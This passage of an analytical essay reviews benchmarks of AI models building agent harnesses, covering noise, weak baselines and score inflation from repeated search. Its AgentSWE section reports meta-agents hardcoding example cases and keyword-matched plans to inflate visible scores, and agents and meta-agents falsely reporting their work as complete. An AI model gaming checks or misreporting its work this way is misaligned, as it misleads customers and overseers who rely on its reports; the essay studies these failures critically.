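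| Claude Opus 4.6, LiveCodeBench | 0.002 | 0.7 of 323 | 0.1 |

On LiveCodeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.557 against the baseline's 0.555, a difference of less than one problem. The model's three runs scored 0.508, 0.585 and 0.579, so another three runs could easily have averaged below the baseline. The same is true of its AIME result and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Terminal-Bench result.

Only Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AIME beat the baseline by a margin that is large compared with the noise. In both cases, the model's worst run beat the baseline's best run, but by only one problem. With three runs on each side, even a margin three times the noise is borderline.

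The Terminal-Bench tasks also had faults. A corrected version released in May changes 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In some, the instructions did not match the tests. Others depended on outside software that had changed, or did not allow enough computing resources for a valid solution. The baselines and the built agents faced the same faults, but a six-task lead is less secure when almost a third of the tasks needed repair.

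The AIME results also seem to contain an error. With 60 problems, every score should be a multiple of 1/60, but none of the six scores for MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 is. All six fit a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. The count of five would change only if the correct AIME averages for these two models were above 0.733.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a substantial gap exists between proprietary and open-weight models. Four of the five averages above the baseline belong to proprietary models, but all four are Claude models. OpenAI's models did worse than most of the open ones in the agentic domains, and GPT-5.3-Codex came last on AIME. GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat it on Terminal-Bench. The open models all ran in Claude Code, a harness Anthropic builds for its own models, which may explain part of the gap.

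### What it means to beat each baseline

Lu and colleagues describe two kinds of human baseline. They treat a "naive agent", a minimal program with standard prompts, as a lower bound, and established harnesses as the level of expert engineering. They name Terminus-2 and OpenHands as the harnesses for the agentic domains but name none for the reasoning domains, so the baseline there appears to be the naive agent.

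The scores support this. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, when it reasons before answering and has no harness, solves 76.0% of the AIME problems from 2024 and 67.3% of those from 2025. Its average is 71.7%, compared with 73.3% for the human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, the model scored 62.0% and the baseline 59.7%. On LiveCodeBench, the model scored 57.5% and the baseline 55.5%, although they may have been tested on different problems.

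The baseline in a reasoning domain is asking the model each question once, so a meta-agent could have roughly matched it by submitting a plain prompt. In 18 of 21 cases, the average score fell below the baseline, a worse result than Lu and colleagues' phrase "rarely match human-engineered baseline policies" suggests. Kimi K2.5's science agents averaged 0.257, about what random guessing among four options would score.

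After twelve hours of work, GPT-5.3-Codex built agents that made Qwen3-8B perform worse. They averaged 21.7% on AIME, 29.6% on GPQA Diamond and 26.6% on LiveCodeBench. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B scores 29.1% and 20.9% on the two years of AIME, 39.3% on GPQA Diamond and 22.8% on LiveCodeBench. The agents may have scored so low because they switched off the model's reasoning or cut it short to save time, though other faults could have the same effect.

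Terminus-2 is a real agent, but calling it expert engineering is generous. The makers of Terminal-Bench released it with the benchmark as the reference agent, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The target model replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, commands and whether the task is complete. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Terminus-2 as a simple loop that types keystrokes into a terminal session that stays open.

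Terminus-2 was also the weakest of the five ready-made harnesses that Ursekar and colleagues ran on Terminal-Bench. The benchmark's public leaderboard listed Terminus-2 at 28.3% and Goose at 35.5%, both with Claude Haiku 4.5. Goose's 7.2-point lead is close to the 6.7 points by which Claude Opus 4.7's agents led Terminus-2 in the Meta-Agent Challenge. So on this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as the engineers who built Goose, a good general-purpose harness. That is a much stronger result than beating a plain prompt, but it doesn't show that the model can match the best human work.

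SWE-Bench has the most demanding baseline of the five. Terminus-2 solved 63.7% of the benchmark's tasks, well ahead of OpenHands, which was built for software engineering. None of the nine models beat Terminus-2 there on average.

### Why runs of the same model differ so much

In 13 of the 39 cases, the standard deviation of the three runs is above 0.1, while the highest for any human baseline is 0.053. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.317, 0.700 and 0.033 on AIME, with the same instructions and time limit each time. GPT-5.4 scored 0.168, 0.500 and 0.068 on SWE-Bench.

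This comparison is a little unfair to the meta-agents. The baseline runs all repeat the same finished program, so their scores vary only by chance, while each meta-agent run produces a new program, so the scores also vary because the programs differ. Three teams of engineers who each wrote a harness from scratch in a day would also get different results, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has measured that here.

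Still, chance in the final test explains only a small part of the spread. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.600, 0.512 and 0.216 on SWE-Bench, while repeated runs of Terminus-2 on the same benchmark stayed within 0.056 of each other. Six of the nine models have a standard deviation above 0.1 on SWE-Bench, but none does on Terminal-Bench. This may be partly because scores on Terminal-Bench were low throughout, so a failed design could not score much below the others.

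The spread of scores matters as much as the average to anyone who wants to use such a system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.565, 0.585, and 0.000 in three runs on GPQA. At that rate, someone who ran it once would have a one-in-three chance of getting a program that doesn't work at all, though a quick test before use would expose the failure.

Running the meta-agent several times and keeping the best program would help. The best of the three runs beat the baseline's average in nine of the 39 cases, while the average of the three runs beat it in five. Some of those nine wins were probably luck, and a real user would have to pick the best program using tasks other than the ones scored here.

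### How the better runs spent their time

Lu and colleagues took six measures from the evaluation logs, such as total running time and number of evaluations, to find out what good runs have in common. They subtracted each domain's average so that easy domains would not distort the comparison, then related each measure to the final score.

Runs with longer gaps between evaluations scored higher, as did runs that lasted longer in total. These two measures predicted the score best. The number of evaluations, the share that succeeded, the timing of the first evaluation and how evaluations were spread over the session had little to do with the score.

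Lu and colleagues take this to mean that successful meta-agents think longer between tests and put more work into the design. They may be right, but these are correlations with at least two other possible explanations.

First, the gaps include evaluation time. A program that makes many attempts at each problem takes much longer to test than one that makes a single call, so a good voting scheme would produce long gaps even if the meta-agent did no extra thinking. Second, the models differ. Claude Opus 4.6 used up its time in eight of its nine reasoning runs, while GPT-5.4 stopped early in all six of its runs and scored poorly. If stronger agent builders also happen to work longer, the two measures will predict the score without causing it. Comparing runs of the same model would help separate these effects, but three runs per domain provide little to compare.

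Contrary to the trend, Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, averaging 0.393 versus 0.262, while taking 46% less time and 23% fewer turns. Making a meta-agent work longer may therefore help little, unless it would otherwise have given up too soon.

In weak runs, models often wrote a minimal program and stopped improving it too soon. In others, they committed early to a design with little potential and spent their remaining attempts on small technical faults instead of switching to a better one.

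The most damaging mistakes involved time limits. Meta-agents rarely checked how much time they had left, and many ran out in the middle of their work. This does no harm if a working version is already in place, as Claude Opus 4.6's scores on AIME show. The programs that meta-agents built could also run out of time, with worse consequences. Because *solve* returns all its answers together at the end, a program that is still working on the last problem when time runs out loses every answer it has found. Lu and colleagues trace several scores of zero to programs that didn't save partial results. An engineer would probably fix this with a few lines of code, but a meta-agent that tests on only a handful of problems may never notice the fault.

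### What the best agents looked like

The best reasoning agents were simple. They ran many attempts in parallel and chose an answer by vote. They varied the prompts so that the attempts would not all make the same mistake, let the model run code, and adjusted the number of attempts to the time left. None used the elaborate designs often described in research papers, such as searching a tree of partial solutions or having a planner assign work to other agents.

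This approach suits AIME better than GPQA. Wrong answers to an AIME maths problem can be spread across a thousand numbers, but a GPQA science question has only four options, so many attempts may agree on the same wrong one. Voting then makes that wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this on GPQA Diamond with two older small models. Voting among 64 attempts raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively.

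The figures may not apply to Qwen3-8B, which is much stronger than these two models and reasons at length before it answers. But they suggest one possible reason why no meta-agent beat the baseline on GPQA, even though the built agents could make up to 2,500 web searches, or about 12 per question.

The best agents for software repair and command-line work ran a model in a simple loop with a few tools. They reused the cached part of the prompt to save time and money, searched for relevant material before the first model call, and had the model check its work before finishing.

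Claude Opus 4.7 built the best SWE-Bench agent, which scored 0.652. (Lu and colleagues describe it as the product of a 12-hour session, although they give the limit for this domain as 24 hours.) It handles a bug report as follows:

1. **Search first.** Before calling the model, the program picks out names of classes and functions from the report and searches the code for them. The model starts with the results in its prompt.
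2. **Find and fix.** The model locates the relevant code, reads it with line numbers, works out the cause and makes a small edit. The prompt tells it to fix one issue only and to keep the change minimal.
3. **Protect the tests.** The program refuses any edit to a test file.
4. **Check before finishing.** When the model signals that it is done, the program checks whether the code has changed at all and whether the changed files contain syntax errors. If it finds a problem, it sends the model back to work.

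The final check takes few resources and catches two basic failures, an empty answer and code that cannot run. It doesn't test whether the edit fixes the bug.

For Terminal-Bench, where tasks range from installing packages to training models, Claude Opus 4.7 built a more general agent that scored 0.427. The agent gives the target model up to 2,048 tokens to reason before each action. It also has a separate tool for writing files, because quotation marks and other special characters in a typed command can corrupt a file's contents. When a conversation exceeds 240 messages, the agent keeps the original task and the most recent messages and drops the rest. Before accepting a final answer, it prompts the model once to confirm that it has met every requirement, since repeated prompts could make the model check endlessly.

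Human engineers had already used all these techniques, and Claude Opus 4.7's achievement was to combine them in a working program. That program solved 38 of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench, compared with 31 for Terminus-2 in its best run. On SWE-Bench, the best agent built by a model solved 163 of 250 tasks, within the range of Terminus-2's three runs (154, 156 and 168). The agents from Claude Opus 4.7's other two attempts at the same job solved 160 and 134.

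## How do models do on later tests of agent building?

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, most of the agents that models built did worse than modest baselines. Four later benchmarks test newer models on other kinds of agent building, and all four include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came close to matching a set of human-made harnesses on one benchmark and averaged 13.7 points out of 100 on another. Since the model is the same, the gap must come largely from differences between the tests.

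### Improving a harness that already works

In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues fix the target model, the tasks and the starting harness, and let the meta-agent change almost any of the harness's code. For each of the development and validation sets, the meta-agent can call the evaluation service up to 100 times and run up to four times as many cases as the set contains, but there is no limit on its own model calls.

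They tested five models, each in OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and its developer's own coding harness. They ran each combination three times on each of four benchmarks, for a total of 180 runs. The table shows each model's normalised gain on each benchmark, averaged over nine runs.

| Meta-agent's model | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
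| Kimi K3 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The researchers resampled the runs 50,000 times and ranked the models each time to see which differences could be luck. Claude Opus 5 clearly ranked first and GPT-5.6 Terra clearly ranked last, but the order of the middle three is uncertain. Models did not consistently do better in their developer's own harness, which beat OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and mini-SWE-agent in 6 of 20.

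A gain can be turned back into a score, which gives a better idea of how good the finished agents were. On Terminal-Bench, the starting harness scores 0.241, so it is 0.759 short of a perfect score. Claude Opus 5 closed 22% of that distance:

final score = 0.241 + 0.22 × 0.759 = 0.41

If we do the same calculation for the other benchmarks, we can compare the results with those of the five ready-made harnesses that Ursekar and colleagues ran on the same target models.

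| Benchmark | Starting harness | Agents built by Claude Opus 5 | Best ready-made harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.73 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.70 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.61 (OpenCode) |
| GAIA | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.51 (OpenHands) |

Claude Opus 5's agents beat the best ready-made harness by about two tasks on each of the first two benchmarks and trailed it by about seven on each of the other two. They beat at least three of the five ready-made harnesses on each benchmark. But nobody had tuned those harnesses for these benchmarks, while Claude Opus 5 could practise on tasks of the same kind.

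Agents with higher gains also tended to cost more to run, except on BrowseComp-Plus. When both models worked in mini-SWE-agent, the agents Claude Opus 5 built for OfficeQA used about 1.8 million tokens per question, compared with about 0.5 million for GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Newer models are better at this work. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive releases from Anthropic, ending with Claude Opus 5, and five from OpenAI, ending with GPT-5.6 Sol. The releases date from November 2025 to July 2026. In all six comparisons, on OfficeQA and GAIA, the last release gained clearly more than the first. Not every release improved on the one before, but at least three of the last four in each series did.

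The gain also depends heavily on the starting harness. The researchers repeated all the runs on two benchmarks with weaker and stronger starting harnesses. The final scores in the table use the same calculation as above.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Its score | Average gain, all models | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Stub | 0.000 | +0.310 | 0.31 |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 0.475 | +0.163 | 0.56 |
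| GAIA | Working research agent | 0.596 | +0.023 | 0.61 |
| Terminal-Bench | Stub | 0.000 | +0.309 | 0.31 |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple shell loop | 0.241 | +0.132 | 0.34 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode, built from source | 0.380 | +0.019 | 0.39 |

Normalised gain is smaller when the starting harness is good, even though the measure adjusts for there being less room to improve. A good harness has fewer obvious faults to fix, and a careless edit can break it. On the research agent, the average gain was less than one task out of 66, and GPT-5.6 Terra made the agent worse on average. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had a normalised gain of 0.19, or about five tasks.

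The final scores matter more to someone who wants a good agent. Meta-agents that started from the GAIA stub built agents that averaged 0.31, while unmodified OpenCode scores 0.475. That person would do better to start from a good harness than to have one of these models build an agent from a stub.

Part of each improvement is also specific to the target model. Ursekar and colleagues ran all 180 finished harnesses, unchanged, with two other target models per benchmark. Claude Opus 5's best average gain on OfficeQA was 0.67 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model it had worked with. The same harnesses gained 0.46 with Grok Build 0.1 and 0.17 with GPT-5.4 mini. On Terminal-Bench, its best gain fell from 0.28 to 0.03 and −0.01 with the other two models. All nine of GPT-5.6 Sol's GAIA harnesses scored zero with Grok Build 0.1 because that model's service rejected their requests.

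Meta-agents that changed more parts of the harness tended to gain more. Only 7 of the 180 runs requested the full records of failed attempts, and meta-agents that spent more of their actions reading test output gained less. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that Meta-Harness produced much better candidates when the meta-agent had the raw records, but theirs was a controlled comparison, while this is a correlation across different models. Claude Opus 5, the best agent builder, spent only about 1% of its actions reading test output, but it may have been the best for other reasons.

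### One harness for three kinds of work

HarnessOpt-Bench allows a separate harness for each benchmark. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a single harness for search questions, office work and general assistance. The starting harness is a simple loop with two tools, one to run shell commands and one to finish. The target model is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the meta-agents all run in the same harness as one another.

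Each meta-agent has up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours, and gets detailed results on 160 development tasks. The final score comes from 448 held-out tasks. Search and office work count twice as much as general assistance. The human baseline combines three harnesses, each made for one kind of work. The table shows the four best of the nine models.

| Harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
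|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Built by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Built by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Built by Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
| Human-made | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 93% of the gap between the starting harness and the human-made ones. About four-fifths of its gain came from the search tasks, where the starting harness had no web-search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol added tools to search the web and fetch pages, and code that removes clutter from the pages. Its harness also switches between different prompts and tools for each kind of work, so it is effectively several harnesses combined into one.

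Huang and colleagues conclude that models can surpass human designs on general tasks, but the difference is only two tasks: 38 of 64 (a score of 59.4) against 36 (56.3). They also ran each experiment only once. The 1.2-point gap in the overall score is just as uncertain, because when one meta-agent evaluated an unchanged harness three times on the development tasks, the scores differed by up to 2.2 points.

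**How they chose the tasks.** On many benchmark tasks the result depends almost entirely on the model, so they reveal little about the harness. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for tasks that a better harness helps to solve. They had four models develop harnesses on a separate set of 320 tasks, and selected 12 varied ones. They then ran 2,329 candidate tasks with all 12 and calculated each task's sensitivity:

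Sens(x) = corr( m_h(x), Q_h(−x) )

Here m_h(x) is the score of harness *h* on task *x*, and Q_h(−x) is its average score on all other tasks. The correlation is calculated across the 12 harnesses, and it is high if those that do well on other tasks also tend to solve this one. The researchers removed nearly all tasks with a sensitivity of zero or below and kept the most sensitive tasks at each level of difficulty.

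This makes it easier to tell good harnesses from bad ones, but the gain of 16.6 points is larger than a new harness would produce on an ordinary mix of tasks. The selection could also favour some models. The 12 harnesses came from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the first three then took the top three places in the ranking, which did not include Claude Sonnet 5. Those three may simply be the best models, but the selected tasks favour the sort of improvements they tend to make.

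Many meta-agents found a good design early, then failed to improve it or made it worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.5 on the development tasks in round 3, but dismissed the result as an outlier without repeating the test and ended up submitting a version that scored 42.6. Qwen3.6-27B peaked at 49.7 in round 10. In round 15, a faulty answer checker crashed 159 of the 160 tasks, and the version Qwen submitted after repairs scored 45.4.

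Going back to the best version would have been an easy safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee a good score on the held-out tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code went back to its best version, but its later rounds only tried small variations of the same design, so it still scored slightly lower on those tasks than Qwen3.6-27B.

Huang and colleagues varied the budget for two models, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2. Both scored higher with 36 hours than with 24, and higher again with 48, with more rounds and steps each time. Good results can be expensive. GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500 in fees for the meta-agent alone, while GLM-5.2's cost less than $40 and scored 2.8 points lower.

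**Office work.** No meta-agent improved on the starting harness by more than 3.3 points on office tasks, and two did slightly worse than it. Huang and colleagues suggest that these tasks need specialised workflows that are hard to discover. But even the human-made office harness beat the starting harness by only 5.5 points, so there was little to gain with this target model.

Models can improve an office harness considerably when the target model is weaker. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the target, the starting harness scored 14.2 on office work, and new harnesses by Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 raised this to 33.0 and 34.0. With a stronger target model, a new harness can lower the score. When Qwen3.7-Max wrote a harness for GLM-5.2, the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

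Huang and colleagues ran a new search for each target model, so these experiments show only that the method works for several models. They don't support the paper's claim that the harnesses are transferable. When Ursekar and colleagues moved finished harnesses to other models, much of the gain was lost.

### Building what a customer asked for

Both of these benchmarks give the meta-agent a score to raise and many tasks to practise on, but a customer who wants an agent may have only a description of the job and a few examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has 25 tasks designed for this situation. The meta-agent must build a complete agent from an empty folder in ten tasks, add a new capability to an existing product such as OpenHands in another ten, and raise a working agent's benchmark score in the remaining five.

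In the creation and editing tasks, the meta-agent gets a written requirement and two example cases to test its work on. The finished agent then runs on six unseen cases, which also cover points that are in the requirement but not in the examples. A language model grades the results from 0 to 100 against a rubric, and an agent that crashes or runs out of time scores zero.

One creation task is to build an agent that translates scientific PDFs. The agent must preserve formulas, data and page layout, link every paragraph to its translation, and produce a viewer that works offline. It has ten minutes per request. In one example, it must translate a four-page English note with a scanned page into Chinese. In one unseen case, it must translate a two-column paper into Japanese, including a paragraph that continues on the next page.

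The table shows the average scores of five models, all running in Codex. For optimisation, the score is the normalised gain as a percentage.

| Meta-agent's model | Creation | Editing | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

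Of the 50 creation runs, 20 scored zero and only three scored above 50. No Claude model took part, so the results do not include the best agent builder from HarnessOpt-Bench.

The ranking of the models is uncertain, because each model did each task only once and scores vary a lot between attempts. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat one editing task under fixed conditions, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. But so many runs scored poorly that bad luck can't explain the generally low scores.

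The example cases often gave the meta-agents misleading signs of success. Eleven creation runs ended with at least 90 points on these cases, but their agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. This gap has two possible causes. Some agents overfitted to the examples, and in one run the meta-agent wrote the two examples into the code. Others may have handled the examples properly but not implemented the parts of the requirement that the examples did not cover.

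The optimisation tasks are a cleaner test of overfitting, because the visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. Scores improved by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Some of this gap may be luck, since the benchmark selects the version with the best visible score. But Wang and colleagues found code written to suit the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. In the most extreme run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code looked for keywords in each office task and applied a ready-made plan for that type of task. This raised the visible score by 59.4 points and lowered the unseen score by 15.1.

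**Many agents have code that looks complete but doesn't work.** In 58% of the unseen creation cases that the researchers traced, the agent failed a basic check, nearly always because it crashed or ran out of time. Code review did not reveal these failures. A language model scored the source code of every finished agent, and, excluding agents built by Qwen3.6, those that scored zero in use received 44.2 points for their code while the others received 45.8.

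Failures can also be silent. One meta-agent had to extend OpenWiki, a program that writes documentation for software. Its version ran without errors on every unseen case but left four of the five required kinds of output empty.

**False reports of success.** That version of OpenWiki also falsely reported that its work was complete. Such false reports occurred in 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered anything. The meta-agents themselves were more reliable. In 9 of the 61 final reports that the researchers checked, the meta-agent made claims that its own records contradict. A false report may be worse than a crash for a customer who can't read code, because a crash makes the problem obvious.

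Wang and colleagues also tested possible remedies. On two creation tasks, giving the meta-agent two example cases instead of none raised the score by 34.3 and 29.3 points, but four examples were no better than two. Telling the meta-agent to write more test cases and run the whole agent raised the score on the PDF task from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between runs, and barely changed the score on the other task. In a separate rebuild of all ten creation tasks, the agents had 25 minutes per case instead of ten. They averaged 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the unseen ones, so lack of time was not the main problem.

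### Building a harness from a specification

An AgentSWE score reflects both the harness and the model inside it. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu et al., 2026) tests the harness alone. It combines the user documentation of twelve existing harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, into one specification for a new harness, which covers features such as tools, permissions, commands and memory. The meta-agent starts from about 70 lines of code that define only the interfaces, and has two hours to write the rest. The finished harnesses averaged about 6,500 lines and ranged from about 1,300 for GPT-5.5 to 16,700 for Qwen3.8 Max.

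Ge and colleagues test the finished harness by replacing the model with a script that always sends the same responses. They then check what the harness sends back, which files it changes, what it prints and how it exits. This removes the randomness of a real model, so a failure must come from the harness.

Some tests need an additional check. For example, one tests whether the harness prevents its reading tool from opening a file outside the project folder. A broken tool that can't open any file would also pass, so Ge and colleagues check that the tool can open a permitted file and count the test as failed if it can't.

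In one study, 19 models built three harnesses each, and each harness went through 328 tests. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, at 53.05%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 46.65% and Qwen3.8 Max at 45.83%. The lowest was 27.44%, and the average across all models was 38.30%.

GPT-6 Astra led overall because it did better than Claude Opus 5 on boundary situations, such as unusual inputs or rules that interact (48.97% against 37.02%). Claude Opus 5 did better on ordinary situations (80.68% against 72.46%). Boundary tests evidently outnumber ordinary ones, since both models' overall rates are much closer to their boundary rates.

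A pass rate of 53% does not mean that half of the harness's features are useless in normal work, because Ge and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult tests. They searched over 21,000 problem reports from users of existing harnesses and wrote variations of tests that had already exposed faults. They also don't report how many tests an established harness would pass.

The meta-agents also scored low because they got no feedback from the tests. Before accepting a harness, the benchmark only checks that it installs and has the required parts. A meta-agent could write its own tests, but it had to work out from the specification what to test. In HarnessOpt-Bench and Evo-Bench, a meta-agent can learn from dozens of failed cases.

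How a harness is organised may also matter. Among harnesses with the same amount of code, those split into more files tended to pass fewer tests, though the correlation was only moderate (−0.42). One possible reason is that some rules, such as those about permissions, have to hold for every tool, and a model can easily forget one of the places where they apply. Ge and colleagues did not test whether reorganising a harness would improve it.

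### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the difference comes from the starting point. Large gains are easiest when the starting harness lacks something obvious, such as web search in Evo-Bench. The starting point also matters within AgentSWE. Its web-research task starts from a basic search agent, which four of the five models improved, and two of them closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score. Its command-line tasks start from Terminus-2, a baseline harness in the Meta-Agent Challenge, and no model closed more than 8% of the gap.

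The standard of comparison matters just as much. Evo-Bench compares models with human-made harnesses that score only 47.5, so a score of 46.3 looks excellent, but GPT-5.6 Sol closed only 24% of the distance to a perfect score. AgentSWE and Doc2Harness compare models with full marks, and their main results include no human baseline. Engineers given the same requirement, two examples and a few hours might also score well below 100, so these two benchmarks can't show how far models are behind people.

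Matching a harness built by engineers may also be easier than it sounds. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 started from a 49-line harness and wrote better ones for themselves. On held-out tasks from five benchmarks, the new harnesses scored within about a point of an engineer-built production harness. But they scored only about 5 points higher than the 49-line harness, so the production harness cannot have been much better than it either. A strong model may need so little from its harness that a short one works nearly as well as a production one.

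The breadth of the job explains most of the remaining difference. A meta-agent can raise its benchmark score by fixing only the most common fault, but a customer's requirement has many parts that have to work together, and one missing part can spoil the whole result. In AgentSWE's PDF task, for example, an agent that leaves a quarter of the text untranslated can get at most 35 points, however good its viewer is.

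Newer models tend to score higher within each benchmark. In Doc2Harness, the pass rate rose from 28.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32.22%, 38.01% and 46.65% for the next three releases. OpenAI's models improved from 34.65% for GPT-5.5 to 43.80% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53.05% for GPT-6 Astra. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a harness built by the newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.468, slightly more than Claude Code's 0.438. Newer models would probably do better on AgentSWE too. But age can't explain why results on AgentSWE look so much worse than those on Evo-Bench, because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both.

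## Why does heavy search against a score overstate the result, even without cheating?

A meta-agent usually tests several versions of its program and submits the one with the highest score. On average, that score overstates how well the program works, even if every test was fair and no version exploited the scoring. Part of the excess is luck, and the rest builds up as the meta-agent keeps using the same test to decide what to try next.

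### The luckiest of twenty equal agents

A measured score X̂ is the agent's true quality X plus an error Z, which depends on the choice of problems and on chance during the run:

X̂ = X + Z

Picking the highest X̂ favours agents with a high X, but it also favours agents with a high Z. To see the effect of Z alone, suppose a meta-agent has built twenty equally good agents, each with a true accuracy of 0.70. It tests them on 60 problems, the size of the AIME development set in the Meta-Agent Challenge. The standard error of each score is

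SE = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 60) ≈ 0.059

The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner should therefore score about 0.70 + 1.87 × 0.059, or 0.81. This looks like a gain of 11 points, but the winner would score about 0.70 again on new problems.

With 732 problems, as in the LiveCodeBench development set, the standard error is 0.017 and the winner scores about 0.73. Test size matters more here than the number of versions. Going from four versions to sixteen raises the expected maximum from 1.03 to 1.77 standard errors above the mean, while using four times as many problems halves the standard error.

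This calculation treats the errors as independent, as if each agent had its own 60 problems, but all the agents face the same ones. If those problems are easy, all twenty scores rise together, which doesn't help any agent win. Suppose every agent always solves 30 of the problems and has a 40% chance on each of the other 30. The average is still 0.70, but the agents' scores can differ only on the harder half. The scores now have a standard deviation of 0.045, and the winner gets about 0.78 instead of 0.81. If all the agents solved the same problems, none would win by luck, though an unusually easy test would still inflate all their scores.

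### When some versions really are better

Real agents differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the genuine share is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose the twenty agents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.03 around 0.70, and their errors are independent. With 60 problems, the winner scores about 0.82, but its true accuracy is just under 0.73, so only about a fifth of its lead over the 0.70 average is real. With 732 problems, the winner scores about 0.76 and its true accuracy is 0.75. With the larger test, the winner's score is more accurate and the winner is also a better agent.

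Many self-improvement loops keep any change that scores higher than the current version. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show how this rule can let harmful changes through. A change that makes a program worse by one standard error still scores higher 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages about half a standard error, so the log records an improvement even though the program got worse.

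They tested such loops with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. When the loop scored instructions on 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items, depending on the setting. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

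Good instructions left little room for real improvement, but the scores still rose. When a newer Qwen model started from competent instructions, loops with 16 items reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. Held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. (These averages come from only four runs per task.)

A search can find a real improvement even when its score is inflated. On the question-classification task, the reported gain from GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, was 38.8 points with 16 validation items. The real gain was 19.2 points, and larger validation sets did not increase it.

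None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried beat the simple rule over whole runs. On the question-classification task, a standard significance test missed much of the available improvement. A small audit, which scored the first and last versions on 64 unused items, worked better for reporting. It removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

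### Why repeated use of a test is worse than a long list

Suppose a meta-agent writes down *k* programs before it tests any of them on *n* problems. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for this case:

Pr(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The largest likely error therefore grows slowly with *k*, as √(log k / n). But a meta-agent normally looks at each result before it writes the next program. If each score can take *m* values, *k* results can come out in up to mᵏ ways, and each could lead to a different final program. The error bound has to cover all of these programs, so log k becomes log(mᵏ), or k · log m, and the bound grows roughly as √(k / n).

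Blum and Hardt show that errors of this size can occur. A searcher can combine random guesses according to their scores and get a result that scores well on the test but does no better than chance on new data.

An honest analysis can also overstate its result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. They split the points evenly into a training set and a holdout set. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations.

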